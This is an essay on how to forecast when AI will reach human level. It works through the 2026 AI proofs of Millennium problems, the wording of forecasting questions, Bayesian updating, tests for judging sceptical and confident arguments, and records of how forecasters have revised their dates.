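The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is another Millennium problem. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are spread among the other numbers. Under the hypothesis, all of these zeros except the negative even integers lie on a single line. Alpöge published a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Two Lean organisations confirmed it the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they made sure that the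 theorem in the files was the real Riemann hypothesis, that the proof used no extra assumptions, and that several independently written programs accepted it.

In his note, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he noticed two quite different ideas at work in a much simpler problem and steered Claude towards a similar setting for the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he writes, and he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

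Even people who had followed the earlier results did not expect this one. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis. A week before it, Metaculus forecasters predicted 2035. According to Williams, superforecasters on LEAP's panel had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

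### Why the answer may still be "no"

By early December the Clay Institute had paid no prize for either problem. Mayland explains in his interview with FRI that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the institute says it is. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the wait began on the day OpenAI released its proof, it would not end before September 2028. So LEAP's answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", although AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

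Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he had read these rules. He will get a Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert, at 10%, will get 0.01. If LEAP had asked whether a correct proof would exist by then, the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81. An expert who said 10% because they thought AI could never be creative enough will look well calibrated on this question, but only because of its rules.

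The answer for 2030 is open. The institute made its decision on the Poincaré conjecture seven years after publication, and the same delay now would last until 2033. It also has to decide how to treat proofs that involve AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules come from a "pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim a prize for Navier–Stokes.

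LEAP's condition for help from AI could also cause trouble, because five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, which he says is far from ready. If he repairs it, some of the five might say that people were about to prove the hypothesis without AI.

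The answer changes with the wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because of Alpöge's guidance. Navier–Stokes is more likely to qualify, because OpenAI's staff organised the work rather than supplying mathematical ideas. A strict judge could still object that they chose which ideas to pass on.

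### Which reasons failed

The doubters were right about the prize rules. They were also right that Olympiad problems differ greatly from research, but that difference held AI back for only a little over a year after its Olympiad gold medal.

The evidence counts against the claim that AI would need an entirely new design. Alpöge worked with a version of Claude, and OpenAI used a stronger successor to its existing models, organised in large teams and equipped with ordinary tools such as Lean. The forecasters on LEAP's panel who gave high estimates had expected something close to this to be enough.

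Whether AI can produce new concepts is harder to judge. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result contains many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he found the full proof completely different. Mathematicians will need months to work out which of its ideas are new. But the doubters argued that AI couldn't solve such a problem because it lacked new concepts, and that argument fails whether AI produced new concepts or the problem didn't need them.

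The base rate misled people because it counted calendar years. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, which is 440 years of full-time work for one person. That total is an upper limit because not all the agents ran from the start. An agent also doesn't get the same amount done in an hour as a mathematician. Still, a rate measured when a few hundred specialists worked on a problem is of little use for predicting progress in a week when a company can add centuries of work.

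It was reasonable to discount what the company leaders said, but the result was unlucky. Hassabis had set himself a deadline of about July 2026 to solve a problem that reporters later identified as Navier–Stokes. Another company solved it two months after that deadline. Discounting leaders' statements fails when an insider is reporting on work in progress that outsiders can't see. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was higher than the panel's mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

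### From mathematics to other work

These results have changed some people's minds about AI in general. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. In August 2026, before either Millennium proof, he dropped that doubt in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) because AI was already solving important open problems. In 2025, Bridson's institute had seen no serious threat to its problems from AI. Bridson now compares mathematics to the canary in the coal mine, an early sign of what will happen in science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* ("Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?").

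Williams describes the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for such proofs doesn't generalize far beyond mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a wedding went well. Ten thousand agents can be wrong millions of times and still succeed if the proof checker Lean accepts one of their arguments. Developers can also train a model on such problems, because a computer can reliably grade every attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitively test, including improving AI itself.

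Much office work lacks such a check. A manager may not learn for a year whether she handled a dispute well, and even then nobody can rerun it. Under LEAP's definition, failure in one large group of such jobs would be enough to make the answer "no".

Yudkowsky's route from mathematics to better AI is the more important one for 2036, because AI researchers might find ways to train models on work that is hard to mark. Epoch AI's result casts some doubt on this route, since the models achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a training method, even though that gain is easy to measure. But those models were weaker than the ones that produced the proofs, and they had only thousands of dollars for experiments, while Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at $10 million or more. Repeating Epoch AI's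 test with an unreleased model and a budget of millions would show whether weaker models and smaller budgets explain the poor result.

To update her 30%, the forecaster asks how much more likely the year's evidence would be if AGI is coming by the end of 2036 than if it isn't. The mathematics alone might justify a factor of two, which would take her to 46%. She uses 1.25 instead because some of the evidence went against AI, including Epoch AI's test and the continued lack of learning on the job. A large factor would also count some news twice, because the modellers whose November forecasts she has already included had seen at least the September and October results. Her odds go from 30:70 to 37.5:70, which is 35%.

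She widens her range to 15–60%. The low end applies if AI masters every task a computer can mark but stays unreliable at the rest. The high end applies if the doubts about learning and judgement are overturned as suddenly as the doubt about mathematics was.

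## Telling informed doubt from dismissal

Results can overturn a technical reason for doubt, as the proofs of 2026 did. But much of the public argument about human-level AI relies on other reasons, such as who profits from a forecast or how its believers talk. Some of these deserve a little weight, while others only give people an excuse not to make a forecast. Confident forecasters take shortcuts too, so readers need tests that apply to both sides.

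### Five questions for any text

1. Does the author name an event, a date and a probability? "Real AI is nowhere near" can never turn out wrong, and neither can "AGI is coming soon".
2. Do the reasons bear on the date? To check, suppose that a reason is completely true, and ask whether it changes the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036. AI companies may use writers' work without paying for it, but that says nothing about how fast the technology will improve.
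3. Does the author say what would change their mind? The most useful answers are things that could happen before the deadline.
4. Does the author hold both sides to one standard? If one wrong forecast discredits the optimists, one wrong forecast should discredit the sceptics too.
5. Does the author admit misses?

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* describes how Dario Amodei did not admit that his forecast had missed. When his deadline for AI to write 90% of code passed, he said that this was already true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, and when pressed he narrowed the claim to "many teams". The essay says that moving a forecast to a later date can be reasonable, but Amodei instead changed what the forecast had been about.

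Few texts pass all five tests, and a newspaper column has little room for a list of past errors. The first two tests matter most, because readers can't evaluate a doubt that lacks a clear target or relevant reasons.

### Past false alarms

Doubters often begin with the long list of failed AI predictions, which is a fair reason to trust confident insiders less. Some also cite false alarms about other things. In his 2024 essay *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*, Scott Alexander responds to the argument that people once panicked about coffee and were wrong, so people who worry about AI are wrong too. He could find no version of it that worked, since one false alarm shows only that alarms can be false. To show that the alarm about AI is probably false, a doubter also has to count the alarms that proved right.

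### Who profits

AI companies benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers regard the companies' claims as marketing. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven quotes an unnamed AI executive who says AGI must always seem six months to a year away, because a later date would not attract top recruits and an earlier one would leave them nothing to do.

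A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it anyway. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of saying "AGI is close" if it is true and an 80% chance if it is not. His saying so favours early AGI by only 1.2 to 1, which would move the forecaster from 35% to 39%. If he would say it in either case, she should stay at 35%. His motive is a good reason to ignore him, but not to lower her forecast below 35%.

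A company's motives can also be a poor guide to whether its claims are true, because the same motive may explain anything it could say. According to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026), even warnings of catastrophe are "mighty convenient" for AI companies, because awe attracts funding and a slowdown might leave more time for profits. On this account, promises, warnings and calls for delay all serve the same interest, so the profit motive can't help anyone work out which of them to believe.

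The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the fullest case of this kind in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They advise readers to ask what a system automates, how it was evaluated, and who benefits or suffers from its use. A hospital buying diagnostic software should ask all of these questions. Asking about evaluation also helps with forecasts, because it exposes weak evidence of progress, but who benefits has no bearing on when AI will reach human level.

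Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) quotes Bender's complaint about whom the news treats as an expert. Its example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only say "Wow". The criticism is fair, since she could have asked how anyone arrived at the number. But the article says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. Someone may reasonably think society should talk about something else, but that is a view about priorities and is compatible with any probability for 2036.

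The sports and culture site Defector went further in September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls such claims about today's AI "laughable on their face" and compares the technology to autocorrect. The comparison is plain dismissal, made in the same month that AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem. But the article also argues that people could decide together not to permit such technology, and that the industry would like everyone to forget this. That argument does bear on when AI will reach human level, because a long political halt is one of the likelier ways for 2036 to pass without AGI.

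### Religion and conspiracy

Heaven's essay for MIT Technology Review compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He says the ingredients are a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth that leads to a better future, and a hope of salvation. He finds all three in Silicon Valley, where Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Heaven adds that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real results.

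Jeremy Cohen, a researcher Heaven interviewed, studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief.

Heaven sees something similar in the reaction to GPT-5. Enthusiasts disappointed by the model in 2025 moved their AGI dates later instead of concluding that AGI was unattainable. But forecasters should move their dates later after disappointing news, and one weak product is poor evidence that something can never be built. Many of the same people moved their dates earlier in 2026, when the news was better, whereas Cohen's immortals never revised anything.

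The comparison does identify a real danger that people who long for a great event, and whose friends all expect it, will accept weak evidence for it and copy each other's dates. A close-knit group's forecasts should therefore count as fewer than they appear. But chants and grand promises would be likely whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so they give little reason to lower the probability that it is near. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in about five years, told Heaven that the real article of faith is the belief that it won't come. His reply has the same flaw as the comparison, because it describes the other side's state of mind and leaves out the evidence.

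Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) likens hopes for AGI to religious beliefs about the end of the world. It also notes that the fastest scenarios require AI to improve itself without human developers, which it calls "a big if". This second point is relevant regardless of the comparison to religion.

### Unpredictable discoveries and vague words

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Some people conclude that if AGI needs new ideas, forecasting it is pointless.

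Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery and doesn't rule out estimating how often discoveries come. A patent office can't describe next year's inventions, but it can estimate fairly well how many applications it will receive. Forecasters can also measure much of what drives AI, including spending and computing power.

If discoveries were unpredictable, that would count against confident late dates as much as early ones. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay by the blogger Yarrow, gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032, partly because AI can't learn from video the way it learns from text. In a footnote about this problem, Yarrow writes that "we have no idea when it will be solved" and doesn't claim to know that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. If we have no idea when the problem will be solved, it can't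 support a probability as low as 0.1%.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book title, told Heaven that he did not have an especially clear definition and was thinking of a field of study. Forecasters who leave the term undefined can claim success or postpone it as they please.

The remedy for a vague question is a better one, such as one with LEAP's definition and named judges. Vagueness alone doesn't make an event unlikely. Nobody can name the day a person becomes old, but most people grow old. A critic who says that "AGI" means nothing can't also say that AGI is far away.

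Sarma and colleagues consider a deeper version of this objection, that AI forecasting may resemble a young science whose practitioners don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle their disputes. They recommend tracking several abilities separately instead of giving up on forecasts.

### Shortcuts on the confident side

A straight line on a graph doesn't prove that a trend will continue, though some forecasters treat it as proof. In 2006 *The Economist* mocked this habit by extrapolating the number of blades on a razor. A trend in AI is more credible if there is a known reason for it to continue. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, became a target that the whole industry planned around. It lasted partly because companies kept paying for it, and such a trend can end when the money runs out.

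Rising benchmark scores may also partly reflect memory rather than ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in a well-known exam benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training.

Deferring to insiders is another shortcut. After the Riemann proof in November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn the public before Congress acted. Insiders see work that outsiders can't, so their views deserve attention. But colleagues who have seen the same internal results don't provide independent evidence. Wang's statement also gives no date or probability.

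Confident forecasters explain away their critics, too. Ben Goertzel, who used Legg's term as the title of his book, told Heaven that pundits had denied every great invention in advance because most people believe only what is in front of their faces. C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so foolish. Critics who say that believers want a god make the same mistake.

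### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is the best-known argument against waiting for experts to agree. It starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. 75% of students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to react, and that nothing will play this role for AGI. He expects that shortly before AGI arrives, most experts will still say it is decades away.

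He supports this with cases of experts who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was about 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran the first one.

Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts say "at least fifty years" about 100 technologies, and five of them arrive within five years. A writer could fill an essay with true stories about those five, but anyone who had bet each time on arrival within five years would have lost 95 bets. A newer case, selected in the same way, is Terence Tao's suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in 2050, which he made 35 days before the proof. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, writing that experts saying "fifty years" is no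 sign that a breakthrough is close, since they were also saying it decades earlier.

His cases therefore support a wide spread of dates and show that an expert's confident "not for decades" is weak reassurance, but they don't show that AGI is near. Fermi is also an odd example of dismissal, because he allowed a 10% chance and continued the research until he had an answer.

The claim that nothing will sound the alarm looks weaker in late 2026, after a mathematical proof led a technology executive and members of Congress to call for action. But there is still no alarm that everyone accepts, since Defector and Prospect treat the warnings as hype or panic.

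Yudkowsky also describes a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more hesitantly than they had spoken about AGI. Doubters can pass the third test by answering this question, and forecasters who expect AGI soon should have to name the least impressive thing they are sure AI will do.

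### "There will be no AGI"

Yarrow (2025), in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, gave 14 reasons for the prediction in the title. The second test can be applied to each:

| Reason given in April 2025 | Does it bear on the date? |
|---|---|
| AI fails puzzle tests that people find easy | Yes, while it remains true |
| AI makes absurd mistakes in everyday use | A little: it shows a gap but not how fast the gap is closing |
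| Progress between versions is modest | Yes, if someone measures it |
| Surveys of experts and superforecasters give much later dates | Yes |
| Most experts doubt that scaling up language models will produce AGI | Only if better methods also take a long time |
| AGI needs deep discoveries that could take decades | Yes, but "decades" needs an argument |
| Well-known forecasters have been wrong before | A little |
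| Financial markets don't expect AGI within five years | A little |
| AI has had hardly any visible effect on productivity | A little |
| AI can't yet replace translators | Yes: LEAP's definition covers such jobs |
| Robotics has made dismal progress | Not under a definition limited to non-physical work |
| Talk about AGI sounds like prophecy | No |
| The people who expect AGI soon are insular and intolerant | Only on how far to trust their forecasts |
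| Nobody has answered these points well | No |

Most of the list is relevant, so the essay is more than dismissal. But it only half meets the first test, because it gives an exact date without defining AGI or stating a probability.

The first reason, which became outdated soonest, referred to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which no model had then scored 5%. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for a commercial model. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's best system had reached about 85% by February 2026. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* puts the average person's score at about 53%, although a time limit encouraged the people tested to skip hard puzzles.

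Yarrow had said in advance, in the comments under the essay, that a high score would show some progress towards AGI, that a low score after several years would show little progress, and that even 100% would not prove a system was AGI. That is a good answer to the third test, but it also means that Yarrow should have become less confident when the score rose so quickly.

The essay does worse on the fourth test. Yarrow's claim that experts' dates are "closer to 50 or 100 years than 5 or 10" fits only their answers to the survey question about automating every occupation. The same researchers gave 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task. Yarrow also recommends the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet as critics of language models. A reader pointed out that LeCun expected human-level AI in several years to a decade, with a long tail, and that Chollet said 2038 to 2048.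 Both doubted the method but did not expect a wait of many decades.

Yarrow does admit mistakes. Within a week, footnotes withdrew a confused comparison with Moore's law and corrected "the stock market" to "financial markets".

The prediction may well come true, since the forecaster's 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 implies that AGI will probably not exist on 1 January 2030. But a correct prediction would not show that all 14 reasons were good.

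### "AGI by 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Heaven describes it as a text for which readers need no hard facts, because it is enough to feel the truth. That is unfair, since the case for 2027 consists largely of estimated growth rates:

| Step in Aschenbrenner's case | How it fares |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Clear date, no probability |
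| By then, AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | A fairly clear target, but much narrower than LEAP's |
| From 2019 to 2023, AI went from preschooler to clever high-school student | A loose comparison: no test puts both on one scale |
| Computing power and algorithms each add about half a factor of ten a year | Bears on the date, and others can check it |
| Turning chatbots into agents will add further gains | Bears on the date, but has no unit |
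| Developers may run out of training data, and progress could stall | Names something that would prove the forecast wrong |
| Sceptics of deep learning have been wrong again and again | The argument from failed predictions, turned round |
| Only a few hundred people understand what is happening | Deference to insiders |
| Pundits who disagree are wilfully blind | Explains doubters by psychology |

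The growth rates are the core of the case. Two rates of half an order of magnitude a year combine to a factor of ten, so effective compute grows 100,000-fold in five years. Aschenbrenner then assumes that this will improve AI about as much as the previous 100,000-fold increase did. He writes that this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". But the lines measure the inputs to AI, and the inference from those inputs to an AI researcher's abilities rests on the comparison with schoolchildren.

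He deserves credit for writing, in the passage on training data, that there is a very real chance that progress will stall. Few writers this confident describe so plainly how their forecast is most likely to fail. He had also started an investment firm focused on AGI, and that financial interest is a reason to check his figures.

Aschenbrenner gives better evidence about the date than Yarrow does, but neither gives a probability, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by January 2030 could call the 2027 date strikingly plausible and still bet on Yarrow's prediction.

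### What a very low probability needs

Yarrow's November essay does give numbers, and soon after publication Yarrow added a still lower one, under 0.02% by the end of 2034. A figure that small can express informed doubt. Astronomers give much smaller chances that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth next year, based on measurements of its orbit.

For the forecaster to move from 35% to 1%, her odds have to fall from 35:65 to 1:99. She would need evidence that is about 53 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2036 as if it does. Six independent findings that each favour "no" by two to one would be enough, but ten findings that all come from the same weakness, such as poor learning on the job, would not be.

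An argument for a tiny probability also has to be extremely reliable. If she is 95% sure that Yarrow's reasoning is sound, and would say 10% if it were not, her probability is 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5%, which is 26 times Yarrow's figure. Even if she were 99.8% sure of the reasoning, she would get about 0.04%, twice Yarrow's figure. Yarrow also argued that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, and that even a million times more data and computing power might not change this. Within a year, AI had solved two Millennium problems. Yarrow could answer that developers had added other things besides scale, such as large teams of agents, but a forecast about AGI has to allow for such additions.

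Multiplying the chances of many necessary steps can also produce a low figure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* does this with ten steps in software, hardware and politics, and gets 0.4%. Listing the steps helps anyone who disagrees see which one to dispute. But small changes to the estimates compound. Ten steps at 58% each also give about 0.4%, while ten steps at 80% each give 11%.

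One reader objected that the steps are correlated, since cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production are likely to happen together. The paper accounts for this in principle by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. This is hard to do fully in practice, because anyone estimating the tenth step has to imagine a world in which nine surprising things have already happened. A list of steps also leaves out routes that skip one of them.

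By the same arithmetic, moving from 35% to 99% would take evidence that favours AGI by the end of 2036 by about 184 to 1. The forecaster has found nothing that strong in either direction, and arguments about motives, religion and psychology hardly change the odds, so she stays at 35%.

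## Revising the forecast and acting on it

The forecaster will need to revise her 35% when relevant news arrives. Something happens in AI nearly every week, so she needs a rule for how much each piece of news should change her estimate.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. Suppose a man put the running question at 40%, or odds of 40:60, just before METR published its November 2026 report on Anthropic. If he thinks such a report is three times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2036 as if it isn't, his odds become 120:60, which is 67%. If he thinks it is only 1.3 times as likely, they become 52:60, or 46%.

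The report supports either choice. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR adds that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Someone who takes the 1.9 at face value might choose a ratio near three, while someone who worries about messier work might choose 1.3.

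In informal polls cited in the report, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure deserves a likelihood ratio close to one, because enthusiastic employees might well report it whether AGI was five years away or 25.

A report should also change a forecast only to the extent that it contains information the forecaster didn't already have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Anyone who believed that estimate had little left to learn from METR's report. Mowshowitz concludes that people who made large revisions in November must have made a mistake earlier.

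Mowshowitz is right about people who had simply ignored the earlier estimate, but his claim is too strong in general. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the leader, so an outside assessor's agreement was new information to people who had discounted the company's own figure.

The forecaster makes no further change for METR's report, because the November forecasts that she has already included rely heavily on it.

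### Why the direction should be unpredictable

A forecast made today should equal the average of the forecasts one might make tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

P(AGI) = P(good news) × P(AGI after good news) + P(no good news) × P(AGI after no good news)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance that AI will reach human level by a certain date. AI will take a test next year and has a 20% chance of passing. She would raise her forecast to 55% if it passed and lower it to 30% if it failed. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 30% = 35%, which matches her current forecast. If she would instead stay at 35% after a failure, the average would be 39%, and she should already be at 39%.

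FutureSearch's rule that the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable is a little too strict, since only the average change has to be zero. In the example, she will probably lower her forecast by five points, but the smaller chance that she raises it by 20 points brings the average change to zero.

Demis Hassabis may be revising his forecast in a predictable direction, which a calibrated forecaster would not do. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. In May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer", he said, according to Tom's Guide. If he expects to move his date nearer again, he should change it now. But two revisions in the same direction prove little, since two coin tosses match half the time. He also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments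 and the public take AGI seriously, so his public dates may not match his beliefs exactly.

The 18 months of underestimates that Todd found are better evidence that forecasters were reacting too slowly. A forecaster who finds such a pattern in her own errors should correct for it once, by the amount she thinks she has been off, and shouldn't assume that it will continue. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median rose by two years in the year to February 2026, after falling for years.

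The forecaster's figure has only gone up, from 5% to 20%, 30% and 35%. She deliberately left the abilities of current AI out of the 5%, knowing that they would probably raise it. The repeated increases would look bad if each figure had been her full opinion at the time. The rule applies from now on, because the 35% is meant to include everything she knows.

### What an uneventful year does

If a year passes without AGI, the probability that a forecaster had given to that year has to go somewhere. She removes it and scales up the rest so that the total is 100% again. How much this matters depends on the shape of her timeline, as Nora and Walter show. Both have a median of 2045 for human-level AI, but Walter gives it a 20% chance by the end of 2031 and Nora only 2%. Suppose it hasn't arrived by then, and they have learned nothing else:

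| | Nora | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2036, seen from 2026 | 8% | 34% |
| Same chance, seen from the start of 2032 | 6% | 17.5% |
| Median, seen from 2026 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Median, seen from the start of 2032 | early 2046 | 2055 |

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, Walter can rule out the 20% he had assigned to the years up to then. Of the remaining 80%, 14 points fall between 2032 and 2036, so his probability for those years becomes 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5%. His new median is 2055, the year by which his original forecast reached 60% (the 20% ruled out plus half of the remaining 80%). Five years without AGI therefore move his median ten years later. He would be following the timeline he published in 2026, though a critic might accuse him of postponing AGI to save his reputation.

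For the running question, suppose the forecaster has put two of her 35 percentage points on 2027. If that year passes with no AGI and no other news, her forecast should fall to 33 ÷ 98, or about 34%. Someone who had put ten of the 35 points on 2027 should drop to about 28%.

More evidence doesn't always make a forecast more precise. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, narrow its uncertainty about when AI would automate coding. It added that signs of delay might widen that uncertainty, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

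### How two forecasters changed their dates

Few people have published as many revisions to their forecasts as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates they gave, up to January 2026, for AGI by the top-expert standard. The last row is derived from an April report by Kokotajlo and colleagues that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

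| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | about 2070 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

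Kokotajlo made his first forecast revision of 2025 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. In August he revised his forecast again and recommended Greenblatt's analysis, and in November he said that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In July, Lifland moved his forecast later because he had corrected errors in the group's model and METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In November, early results from the new AI Futures Model added two more years.

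In early 2026, however, the evidence pointed to earlier dates. New models kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent had also reached yearly revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies stood by their early dates in private as well as in public, and the group gave that a little weight.

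The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues now all expect it in 2027.

Some of the apparent movement in forecasts comes from comparing different kinds of figures. Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast, but they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. His median in April 2025 had been 2028. Some journalists also mistook the dates on the AI Futures Project's website for his, when the site was using Lifland's inputs. The group's decision in August to assume no slowdown could also bring a date forward without any news about AI, at least for members who had been allowing for a slowdown.

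### How the LEAP panel moved

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked LEAP's panellists one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

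Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average moved by only 0.07. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, which could mean that the superforecasters were catching up with the evidence or deferring to the experts.

These averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. While 74% of the 264 people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If those 69 had each chosen a direction by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time. The rise in the averages is better evidence of a real shift than the number of people who made large changes. They all lived through the same nine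 months, so those who moved more than one level in opposite directions can't all have read the news correctly, though some may just have read the scale differently the second time.

### Responsiveness or noise

Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back within two years. Sarma and colleagues, writing before it moved back, called the 2025 shift to later dates a healthy sign that forecasters were responding to evidence. A sceptic could reply that someone who had ignored all the news since January 2025 would have ended up with much the same forecast.

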